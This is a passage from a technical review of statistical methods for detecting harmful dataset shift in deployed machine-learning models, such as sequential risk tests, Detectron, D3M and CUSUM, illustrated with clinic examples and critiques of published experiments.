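where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of past losses. They limit λ to at most 1/(2ε) and set it to zero when μ̂ is below ε. This protects the gambler's wealth while the model works well. But if μ̂ is the average of all past losses, it stays below 15% for more than 3,300 patients after the jump, and she bets nothing until then. The running average has returned through the choice of bet.

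Their remedy is a sliding window that drops old losses. If the gambler estimates μ̂ from the last 50 losses, μ̂ will typically pass 15% about 13 patients after the jump. The bets still depend only on the past, so the false alarm guarantee still holds. But a short window is noisy. If the true error rate is 10%, 50 patients have a 12% chance of including eight or more errors, in which case she places a bet that loses on average.

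Timans and colleagues tested this on a system that flags outliers among photographs. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps, with one labelled image per step. The risk limit and the permitted false alarm probability were both 10%. They ran 50 trials, monitoring the system at many settings of its flagging threshold. The table gives the average delay over these settings and the share of settings with a false alarm rate above 10%.

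| Method | Delay, all past losses | Delay, last 50 losses | Settings with too many false alarms (all past / last 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 563 | 349 | 0% / 0% |
| Empirical-Bernstein test | 807 | 833 | 0% / 0% |
| Alarm when the observed average exceeds 10% | 408 | 77 | 4% / 71% |

The observed average is fast because it ignores chance variation, whereas the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas adds confidence bounds. The empirical-Bernstein test is closer to their method, but it also uses a fixed limit, so the table does not compare the two proposals directly.

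The window's benefit varied between applications. For a ship's gas turbine that slowly wore out, a window of 50 reduced the average delay from 1,416 steps to 394. For satellite images of land use over several years, it reduced the delay only from 262 to 239. Larger batches also shortened the delay. In the outlier experiment with the 50-step window, labelling ten images per step instead of one reduced the delay from 349 steps to 176, but required about five times as many labels by the time of the alarm.

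Methods that start a new test at every observation, or that use backward confidence sequences, also exclude the good period. But they usually limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one.

Zhang and colleagues keep the running risk because they want to detect persistent degradation, and they regard tests of the risk at each step as designed for momentary violations. This choice is reasonable if a brief rise in risk does little harm. But a jump from 10% to 30% that never reverses is also persistent, and the running risk still takes 3,334 patients to reflect it.

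### Reducing the number of labels

All these tests need true labels, and a clinic may be able to confirm only a few diagnoses a week. Zhang and colleagues use a second model to supply synthetic labels for the other patients, then correct these labels with the few true ones. They call the method prediction-powered risk monitoring. At each step, the estimate of the risk is

R̂ = η·A + (B − η·C),

where

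- A is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, judged by the synthetic labels;
- B is the average loss on the labelled cases, judged by the true labels;
- C is the average loss on the same labelled cases, judged by the synthetic labels;
- η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

Suppose that η = 1 and that the clinic's model is wrong for 12% of the unlabelled patients and 9% of the labelled ones, according to the synthetic labels. The true diagnoses show that it is wrong for 14% of the labelled patients. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate among the labelled patients by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

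The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the second model is. The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so ηA and ηC have the same expected value and cancel, leaving the expected value of B, which is the true risk. η may change over time as long as it depends only on earlier data. Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into the same pair of bounds as before, and the false alarm probability is again at most δ_S + δ_T. The terms no longer cancel if the clinic chooses to label unusual patients, because A and C would then describe different groups.

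Good synthetic labels make the estimate less variable. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step, the best choice is

η = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(synthetic loss)).

If the synthetic losses are unrelated to the true ones, η is zero and the method uses only the true labels. Suppose instead that both error rates are 20%, the correlation between the losses is 0.8, and there is one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones. Then η is 0.75, and the variance of each step's estimate falls from 0.16 to 0.064.

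The saving in time is smaller than this suggests, because the confidence bounds depend on the estimate's range as well as its variance. The estimate can now lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, which widens its range from 1 to 2.5. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only when the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They allowed a false alarm probability of 25% (20% for the target and 5% for the source), which is far less strict than the usual 5%. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and used a much deeper network for the synthetic labels. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm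 during the experiment. When they used a squared loss and replaced the second network with the monitored model's own confidence, the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on tasks that included medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. From step 200, they introduced harder questions, which a larger model had also failed to answer. The risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530.

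Better synthetic labels led to earlier alarms. With labels from GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, the average alarm came at step 450. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest, it came at step 509, or step 528 if η was fixed at 1 instead of adapting to the data. Even GPT-4.1's labels reduced the number of true labels needed only from about 530 to 450, and this took about 6,750 synthetic labels. The saving is worthwhile if a specialist has to provide each true label and synthetic labels cost almost nothing. In separate runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its target at every step.

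### Monitoring calibration

A model can keep the same error rate while its probabilities become less reliable. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes PITMonitor, a sequential test for changes in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often outcomes occur. PITMonitor also needs the true outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts a probability distribution for how long each patient will stay in hospital. When a patient leaves, the clinic records U, the probability that the model had given to a stay of that length or shorter. U is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the model is perfectly calibrated, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model is too confident, too many stays are much shorter or longer than predicted, so the values of U cluster near 0 and 1.

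PITMonitor tests whether the values of U keep the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. It converts each new value to a conformal p-value, then bets that new p-values will fall where earlier ones have concentrated. If 3% of earlier p-values lie in one of 100 equal intervals, a new one in that interval multiplies the stake by about 3. Because the time of change is unknown, the method starts a new bet at every step t with 1/(t(t + 1)) of the initial wealth. If calibration never changes and the values of U are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

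Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it. At α = 0.05, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in the other 96.2%. The mean delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input space and spread. ADWIN, an older method that compares averages over a window of changing length, had mean delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations for the same three changes, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams. That false alarm rate applies only to this benchmark, because ADWIN limits false alarms within each window but has no guarantee for the whole stream.

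PITMonitor is also weaker after a long stable period, because a bet that starts late has only a tiny share of the wealth. The method is subject to test-time contamination too.

The method tests for any change in calibration, whether or not the change is harmful. It raises no alarm for a model that stays as overconfident as it has always been, and it may raise one for a model that becomes better calibrated. Farran acknowledges this and suggests inspecting the histogram of U after an alarm to see which way calibration has moved.

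A rise in risk can also leave calibration unchanged. If the clinic admits more patients whose stays are hard to predict, and the model correctly gives them wide distributions, U remains uniform. PITMonitor is then unlikely to raise an alarm, even though the typical prediction error has grown.

To detect probabilities that have become worse, the clinic could run the risk-monitoring algorithm with the Brier score as its loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas did this in a simulation with a relative tolerance of 10%, and again the more harmful the label shift was, the fewer cases it took to detect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how predictable the outcomes are, so after an alarm the clinic would still have to find out which had changed.

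## Tests for harmful change that use no labels

A clinic whose diagnoses arrive months late, or never, cannot use a test that needs true labels, and a test for any change in the inputs would also raise alarms for benign shifts. Several researchers have looked for a quantity that the clinic can compute without labels and that rises with the risk. Any such test must assume a link between this quantity and the risk, because a concept shift can make the model wrong without changing the X-rays.

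### Comparing outlier scores

Kamulete (2021), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, objects that tests of equal distributions raise alarms over minor differences even when the model still predicts well. Kamulete's own test, D-SOS, has the null hypothesis that the target sample is not substantively worse than the source sample. "Worse" refers to outlier scores, which are higher for more troubling cases. The score might measure how isolated an X-ray is from the source data, or how uncertain the model is about it. The test then has four steps:

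1. Compute the score for every source and target case.
2. For each possible threshold, find the contamination rate of each sample, which is the share of its cases that score above the threshold.
3. Combine the differences between the two samples into one number, giving more weight to high thresholds.
4. Use a permutation test to decide whether this number is high enough for an alarm.

If 5% of source patients and 12% of target patients have very uncertain predictions, D-SOS counts the difference towards an alarm. If the target share is 2%, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores might raise an alarm, but D-SOS would not, because the target sample is better.

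The source scores should come from data held out from training, as with conformal test martingales. Otherwise the test is invalid, according to *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the software's documentation.

The test detects harm only if high scores go with high losses, which depends on the choice of score. In a demonstration with measurements of 150 iris flowers, the target sample contained only the most typical flowers. A score based on isolation did not signal a harmful shift. Scores based on prediction error and uncertainty did, because two of the species overlap in the region where flowers are most common. Without labels, the clinic could use the uncertainty score but not the prediction error.

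D-SOS also doesn't let the user specify how large an increase in error rate to tolerate. It compares the observed scores with those from shuffled samples, which are equally good on average, so with enough data even a small rise in the scores will trigger an alarm.

### Training models to disagree

Two classifiers may do equally well on the clinic's source X-rays but disagree about most of the new ones. The source data then give no reason to prefer either, so the clinic should trust the deployed model less. Detectron, the method of *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, searches for such classifiers:

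1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model. Reward it for correct predictions on the labelled source data and for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch.
2. Remove the new cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Train up to five in this way.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model.
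4. Repeat the procedure on 100 source batches of the same size. Raise an alarm if the new batch has a higher disagreement rate than 95% of them.

With m new cases, the reward for each disagreement has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all 50 cases in a batch counts for slightly less than one correct source prediction (50/51). A classifier should therefore not give up any accuracy on the source data to gain disagreement on the new cases.

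The source batches in step 4 are necessary because a flexible classifier can eventually learn to disagree on any small batch. When the researchers trained the classifier for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both source and target batches, and the difference disappeared.

The null hypothesis is that the expected disagreement rate is no higher on the target than on the source. Detectron also assumes covariate shift. A second version of the test averages all the classifiers' predicted probabilities and compares the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty, between source and target.

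The researchers tested Detectron on three datasets with shifts that lower a model's accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the third contains heart disease records from several health systems. The table gives the detection rates at the 5% level with 10, 20 and 50 new cases.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
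|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 54% / 83% | 97% / 100% / 96% | 24% / 57% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 56% / 92% | 97% / 100% / 100% | 45% / 88% / 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 7% / 5% / 12% | 16% / 38% / 87% | 13% / 22% / 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% / 4% / 4% | 11% / 59% / 59% | 15% / 51% / 98% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities, which performed best in the 2018 benchmark, had a detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 barely above its false alarm rate. Detectron needs far fewer cases than the other tests. All three shifts were harmful, so these results don't show how it responds to benign shifts. The 5% limit on false alarms applies when the source and target distributions are equal, because the threshold is set using source batches.

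*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benign shift that would cause a false alarm. The deployed model classifies every case correctly, including new cases from a region with no source data. Another classifier can match it on the source data but disagree with it throughout the new region. The disagreement rate is then high, although the model's error rate is still zero.

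They also ran Detectron on data from a US health survey. Its power against the harmful shifts was 96% to 98%, but about 60% of its alarms were false. It also raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 trials with the first 100 cases, before any shift had begun, and in 1,493 trials with the first 1,000. A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would have raised about 85. Benign shifts cannot have caused these alarms, because there was no shift to detect. Something in the experiment must have upset the calibration, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about how Detectron responds to benign shifts.

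Detectron can also miss harm if the type of model is too simple. There may then be no alternative classifier that matches the deployed model on the source while disagreeing with it on the target, even when the deployed model is wrong on the target.

### A flaw in the usual disagreement loss

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the existing surrogates, including Detectron's, are not Bayes consistent. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a classifier trained on one of them may not disagree as much as possible on the target and as little as possible on the source, which is the real objective.

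A short calculation shows why the number of classes matters. Detectron's surrogate rewards the new classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all classes except the one the deployed model predicts. Take a kind of image that the deployed model classifies correctly and that is r times as common in the target as in the source. If agreement on the source and disagreement on the target have equal weight, the real objective favours disagreement whenever r is above 1. With K classes, the loss is lowest when the new classifier assigns these probabilities:

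- 1/(1 + r) to the deployed model's class;
- r/((K − 1)(1 + r)) to each other class.

For r = 5 and ten classes, the new classifier gives the deployed model's class a probability of 16.7% and each of the others 9.3%, so it still predicts the same class as the deployed model. In general, it wrongly agrees whenever r is between 1 and K − 1. With two classes, that range is empty. At r = 5, the other class then gets 83%, and the classifiers disagree as intended. Detectron gives disagreement a much smaller weight, which moves the range to higher values of r but does not eliminate it.

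The flaw should mainly reduce power. Detectron uses the same loss on the source batches, so its threshold still reflects the disagreement the loss produces when nothing has changed. Marchant and colleagues propose a consistent surrogate and report that it gives the test higher power. In separate experiments on bounding a model's error, it produced more disagreement than the existing surrogates in almost 80% of scenarios. A clinic that only distinguishes pneumonia from no pneumonia would not have this problem with Detectron's loss, because it has only two classes.

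### Disagreement without the training data

To run Detectron, a hospital has to keep its training data available and train new classifiers for every batch. Privacy rules may forbid the first, and the second takes a lot of computation. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. The last layer of their network gives a probability distribution over the scores for each class, instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this distribution produces alternative predictions without further training:

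1. Take a batch of held-out source cases and record the deployed model's predictions, which come from averaging over the distribution.
2. Sample many alternative sets of predictions. For each set, compute the share of cases on which it differs from the deployed model, and keep the highest share.
3. Repeat this for many source batches and store the results.
4. Do the same for a batch of unlabelled target cases. Raise an alarm if its highest share is in the top α of the stored results.

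Nguyen and colleagues derive error rates for an idealised version that searches every classifier with a low source error. The theory covers two classes and assumes no concept shift. Its null hypothesis is that none of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. The false alarm probability is then at most

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)),

where n is the number of training cases, d is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the class of models is), and ε₀ is a safety margin for the difference between training error and true error. With 10,000 training cases and a margin of 0.05, nε₀² is 25. For a linear model with ten features, d is 11 and the exponential is about one in a million. With 30 features, d is 31 and the exponential exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that.

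The theory also shows when the test has power. Let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement from source to target, and ε_f the deployed model's error rate on the source. The number of target cases needed grows with 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², so the theory guarantees power for a model with a 10% error rate only if ξ exceeds 20 percentage points. If the maximum disagreement is at least as high on the source as on the target, power stays close to the false alarm rate, however much data the clinic collects. This is more likely with a poor model, because many different classifiers can match its accuracy on the source.

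These guarantees concern disagreement, and its link to risk is less certain. If the true labelling rule is in the class of models and has not changed, a rise in error does imply more disagreement, because the true rule itself disagrees with the deployed model more often. To show that more disagreement implies a rise in error, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between source and target, and ε is the alternative classifier's source error. But total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, including disagreement between two given classifiers. The probability of disagreement can therefore rise by at most κ, so the condition cannot hold when the distributions differ. A benign shift like the one with the perfect classifier could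 still trigger an alarm.

With 10, 20 and 50 cases, D3M detected 40%, 45% and 74% of the shifts on CIFAR-10.1, 89%, 93% and 99% on Camelyon17, and 38%, 25% and 69% on the heart disease records. The heart disease rates had standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best existing methods. However, they ran it at the 10% level, while their figures for Detectron's disagreement version are identical to those published earlier for the 5% level. They also leave out Detectron's entropy version, which did better on the heart disease records.

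There is some evidence on how D3M handles benign shifts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the target, performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. The results depend on a temperature setting that controls how varied the sampled predictions are. If it is too high, D3M detects every harmful shift but also raises false alarms constantly.

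### Monitoring predicted errors

Running any of these one-off tests every week would again multiply false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues instead adapt the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to data without labels. The most direct way to do this is to train a second model, an error estimator, to predict the deployed model's loss for each input, and to use its predictions in place of the true losses. The estimated risk is then inaccurate if the error estimator is inaccurate on new patients.

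These tests therefore only need an estimator that separates large errors from small ones, which can be easier than the original task. For example, if the deployed model does badly on one group of patients, the estimator has to recognise the group but doesn't have to diagnose anyone in it. The tests could also use other quantities that correlate with error, such as how close a well-calibrated model's predicted probability is to 50%.

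The calibration step uses labelled source data that played no part in training the estimator:

1. Choose a grid of thresholds q for the true loss and q̂ for the predicted loss. A case counts as a large error if its true loss is above q, and the estimator flags it if its predicted loss is above q̂.
2. For each pair of thresholds, compute the share of large errors that the estimator flags and the share of flags that are false.
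3. Discard pairs for which 20% or more of the flags are false. From the rest, choose the pair that catches the most large errors.

With the 0–1 loss and q = 0, a large error is a wrong prediction. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled source patients and its model is wrong for 100 of them. The estimator flags 90 patients, including 75 of those 100. It catches 75% of the errors, and 15 of its 90 flags, or 17%, are false. Those 15 patients are 1.5% of all source patients.

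After deployment, the estimator flags 20% of new patients. If false flags are no more common than before (1.5% of patients), the model must be wrong for at least 20% − 1.5% = 18.5% of new patients. The test puts a confidence sequence around this figure and raises an alarm when its lower bound exceeds the tolerance plus an upper bound on the source error rate (10% in the sample). The null hypothesis is that the running share of large errors never exceeds the source share by more than the tolerance.

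The guarantee on false alarms requires that, at every time t,

(1/t) Σ P_i(flagged, loss ≤ q) ≤ P_S(flagged, loss ≤ q),

where the sum runs over the first t target cases and P_i is the distribution of the i-th case. In the example, the running share of false flags must never exceed 1.5% of patients. The false alarm probability is then at most δ_S + δ_T, as in the test with true labels.

An ordinary covariate shift can violate the condition, although Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large violation would require a shift specifically towards the rare cases with a low true error but a high predicted one. If the kinds of patient that the estimator flags become twice as common, and the model is wrong about them as often as before, false flags double to 3%. An alarm would still be correct, because errors have also increased. But if the flagged group grew to 20% of patients while better scans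 made the model right about nearly all of them, the test would raise an alarm even though the error rate had fallen.

In their experiments, the condition held in only about half the cases. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. They checked the condition at the end of each stream, but the guarantee requires it to hold throughout. Subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but the clinic would need labels to know how much to subtract.

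### A more sensitive version

The estimator misses some errors, which weakens the test. In the example, the 18.5% includes only flagged errors, but the test compares it with all source errors, 10%. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a more sensitive version that compares the 18.5% with only the flagged source errors, 7.5%. Ignoring the statistical margins, the difference is 20% − 1.5% − 7.5% = 11 points, which equals the difference between the shares of patients flagged in the target (20%) and the source (9%).

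The sensitive version thus tests whether the estimator flags more patients than before. Its guarantee covers only errors that the estimator catches. If the model's error rate stayed at 10% but the estimator began to catch every error, flagged errors could rise from 7.5% to 10% of patients. An alarm would then be correct under this null hypothesis, even though the model was making no more errors than before. The main experiments use the sensitive version. The original version had fewer false alarms but much less power, and it detected none of the shifts in a dataset of California house prices.

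Amoukou and colleagues created shifts in four tabular datasets by removing some cases from the training data, for example 80% of those with a high value of one feature, and bringing them back after deployment. The error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Even so, the share of false flags stayed below 25% in almost all of the shifted data, though it sometimes reached 40%.

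Across these datasets, the sensitive version had an average power of 83%, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using predicted losses directly gave a power of 67%, with 41% of alarms false. These results are hard to compare because each method was judged by its own standard, which counted a shift as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm with true labels. About 41% of the 7,273 shifts were harmful by this standard for the sensitive version, but only 17% were for the method using predicted losses. When fewer shifts are harmful, a larger share of alarms tends to be false.

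The experiment on US census data defined harm by the true error rate, with a tolerance of zero. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The shift began after 3,300 cases.

| Method | Power | Alarms that were false | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive version | 48% | 1.9% | case 3,727 |
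| Predicted losses used directly | 1% | 19% | case 4,945 |

On average, the sensitive version raised an alarm about 430 cases after the shift, and its alarms were nearly always correct. But it missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

Zhang and colleagues object that the calibration assumptions behind label-free monitoring are hard to validate and that such methods typically need many samples. The evidence supports the first objection, since the condition failed about half the time and this could not be detected without labels. The number of samples needed depends on the shift, but the method's 48% power on census data suggests that many real changes are too small for it to detect. Prediction-powered monitoring avoids the calibration assumption by requiring a few true labels at every step.

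### Models that adapt during use

Some deployed models update themselves on unlabelled target data, a practice called test-time adaptation. This may keep the error rate down after a mild shift, but it can also make the model worse. Schirmer and colleagues extended sequential risk monitoring to such models in 2025.

When the model changes, the running risk can still be defined as the average expected loss of each version on the cases it handled. Finding a stand-in for the loss is harder. An error estimator trained on the original model's mistakes may not detect those of later versions. Uncertainty is also a questionable stand-in because some adaptation methods train the model to make more confident predictions, so its uncertainty can fall while its error rate rises.

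As Zhang and colleagues point out, the method of Schirmer and colleagues requires assumptions about the error rates of the models that supply the synthetic labels. A clinic without true labels cannot check these error rates on its new patients, and if the model adapts, they may change after every update.

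## How false alarms should be counted

A clinic that tests a new batch of patients for dataset shift every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days without any shift (1 − 0.95³⁰). Advocates of one-off and sequential tests disagree on how to address this. The clinic can make each one-off test stricter or switch to a sequential method. If it switches, it must also choose whether to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm or the frequency of false alarms.

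### Correcting one-off tests for repeated looks

Daily batches give independent tests, but a clinic may instead recompute one estimate as its data accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. They tossed it up to 1,000 times and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound,

p̂ − 1.28 × s/√t,

where p̂ is the share of heads after t tosses and s is the sample standard deviation. This bound should exceed 0.6 about 10% of the time. It met that standard when they looked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they kept looking as the tosses came in, the share of sequences in which the bound had exceeded 0.6 at least once soon passed 10%. A betting bound stayed within the limit either way. Using a larger multiple than 1.28 would only postpone the problem, because an average that is checked forever eventually strays from its true value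 by any fixed number of standard errors.

Splitting the permitted error probability among the looks fixes this, but it makes the bounds much looser. Suppose the clinic looks after every 25 tosses and allots each look half the error probability of the one before. The bound then lies about 11.6 percentage points below the observed proportion of heads after 200 tosses and 11.4 points below after 1,000, because the stricter error level at each look cancels the benefit of the extra data. If the allotted probability instead shrinks with the square of the number of looks, the margin falls from 10.8 points after 200 tosses to 6.1 after 1,000. With a single look after 1,000 tosses, the margin would be 2.0 points.

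Much of this loss comes from overlapping data. The bounds after 975 and 1,000 tosses are almost the same and usually fail together, but the correction counts their failures as if they happened separately.

This objection has little force when the tests are few, planned and based on separate batches. Suppose the clinic audits its model once a quarter and tests each batch at the 1.25% level. The probability of at least one false alarm in the year is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary for a 5% limit. The clinic can also use any one-off test, including those with no sequential version. To keep 80% power, each audit needs about 54% more patients than a single test at the 5% level. With 365 daily tests, however, each batch would need to be about 3.2 times as large as for a single test.

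Separate audits also don't combine evidence. If a slight shift gives a p-value of 3% in each of four quarters, no audit raises an alarm, although the combined p-value is about 0.05%.

### A month without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in a simulated month of daily monitoring. The simulation used about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a standard dataset based on the US census. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same records as the reference data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

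| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier telling new data from reference data | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference, a kernel method | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

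The result for the stability index in small batches is believable because it follows from the fixed threshold. Potgieter and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 23.6% for one feature with 50 customers, even at the higher threshold of 0.25. With 14 independent features at that rate, at least one would cross the threshold on 98% of days.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Each figure is an average over only five random seeds, or 150 simulated days. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days a month, and the last three detectors stayed well below that. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for these three, but the figures in the tables are identical with and without it. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but for 14 features it should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Averaged over all batch sizes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov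 test raised an alarm on 0.7% of days and the maximum mean discrepancy on 0.6%, so the tests reported as uncorrected may have used the corrected level too. The study therefore cannot show how much the correction helps.

Sampling from the reference data also removes variation that a real month would contain. A hospital's patients differ between weekdays and weekends, for example, and an alarm over that difference would be correct for a test that looks for any change, even if the hospital doesn't want it. A low count of false alarms can also mean that a detector is insensitive. The maximum mean discrepancy raised few false alarms, but it also detected almost none of the age shifts that Singh added in a separate experiment.

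### Two promises about false alarms

Let τ be the number of observations up to the first alarm, with τ = ∞ if there never is one. A sequential method can make either of two promises about what happens when nothing changes:

- the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, so P(τ < ∞) ≤ α;
- the average run length is at least γ, so E[τ] ≥ γ.

If a method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, its average run length is infinite, because it never raises an alarm in at least a fraction 1 − α of streams without a shift. A method that guarantees only a minimum average run length may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. As *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) explains, a test with the same false alarm probability α at every step has an average run length of 1/α. At α = 0.001, for example, it raises a false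 alarm after 1,000 observations on average.

An average run length can be converted into a probability for a limited period. For common detectors, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, which makes the mean a complete summary, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* points out. The probability of a false alarm within n observations is then

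1 − exp(−n/ARL),

where ARL is the average run length. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this to blood tests after a heart attack. With an average run length of 180 measurements, the probability of a false alarm within 60 measurements is 28%. With 1,203, it is 5%. Among patients who survived, the actual shares with an alarm were higher, at 39% and 23%. The paper attributes the excess to real but smaller changes in the survivors' potassium levels. A doctor looking for patients in danger would still regard those alarms as false.

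For other detectors, the average run length can be misleading. If a detector raised a false alarm immediately in nine streams out of ten and ran for 100,000 observations in the tenth, its average run length would be about 10,000. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stricter guarantee that rules this out by limiting the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m observations, wherever the stretch begins. If the times to false alarm are exponentially distributed, a 5% limit with m = 60 corresponds to an average run length of about 1,170.

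The choice of promise affects the delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no detector with a given average run length has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change. In 1971 Lorden therefore compared detectors by their worst-case expected delay. When the distributions before and after the change, P and Q, are both known, the smallest achievable value for long run lengths is approximately

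ln γ / KL(Q‖P).

This formula does not include the time of the change, but the bound that Liu and colleagues proved for methods that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm includes the logarithm of that time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that such methods often take longer to detect a change.

If a normal distribution's mean rises by one standard deviation, KL(Q‖P) is 0.5. The formula then gives a delay of about 14 observations for a run length of 1,000 and 18 for a run length of 10,000, so making false alarms ten times as rare adds fewer than five observations to the delay.

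### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the classic detector with a bounded average run length. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It multiplies the evidence from successive observations but never lets the total carried forward fall below 1:

W_t = max(W_{t−1}, 1) × q(x_t)/p(x_t),

where p and q are the probabilities of the observation before and after the change. If the user raises an alarm when W_t reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ.

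Suppose the clinic wants to detect a jump in its model's error rate from 10% to 30%. Each error multiplies W by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. With γ = 1,000, seven errors in a row raise an alarm, no matter how many correct predictions came before. After the jump, ln W grows by an average of 0.154 per patient, so W takes about 45 patients to reach 1,000. Without the floor at 1, W would have fallen so far during 10,000 patients at the old error rate that it would take about 7,600 more to recover. In the same situation, the running risk took 3,334 patients to pass a 15% limit.

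The figure of 45 patients also matches Lorden's formula. But using this CUSUM requires knowing both error rates, and for most monitored quantities the clinic would not know either distribution.

The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM but requires less knowledge. It adds up how far each observation lies above the average so far, after subtracting a small allowance, and raises an alarm when this sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. With an allowance of 0.05, a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30% adds about 0.15 per patient at first, so the sum takes about 33 patients to reach a threshold of 5. The threshold doesn't automatically correspond to a particular false alarm rate, so the user has to find a suitable threshold from simulations or from past data without a change.

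### Restarted tests and e-detectors

The clinic can turn any sequential test into a change detector by starting a new copy at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any copy does. The copy that starts at the change uses only data from after the change, so the detection delay is at most the time that copy needs to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Lorden's result that if each copy has a false alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ.

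At the conventional δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 patients. A clinic that sees 40 patients a day could average two false alarms a day and still be within the guarantee. The actual run length may be longer, but the clinic cannot rely on that. Guaranteeing an average run length of 10,000 patients would require δ = 0.0001, which raises the detection delay in the CUSUM example from about 20 patients to about 60.

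Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise this approach to cases where the user does not know the distributions. Imagine that a new gambler arrives at every observation with a wealth of 1 and bets that a change has just happened. Let M_t be the combined wealth of everyone who has arrived so far. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, combined wealth grows on average only as fast as new money comes in. By the time of the alarm it therefore averages no more than the number of observations:

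E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

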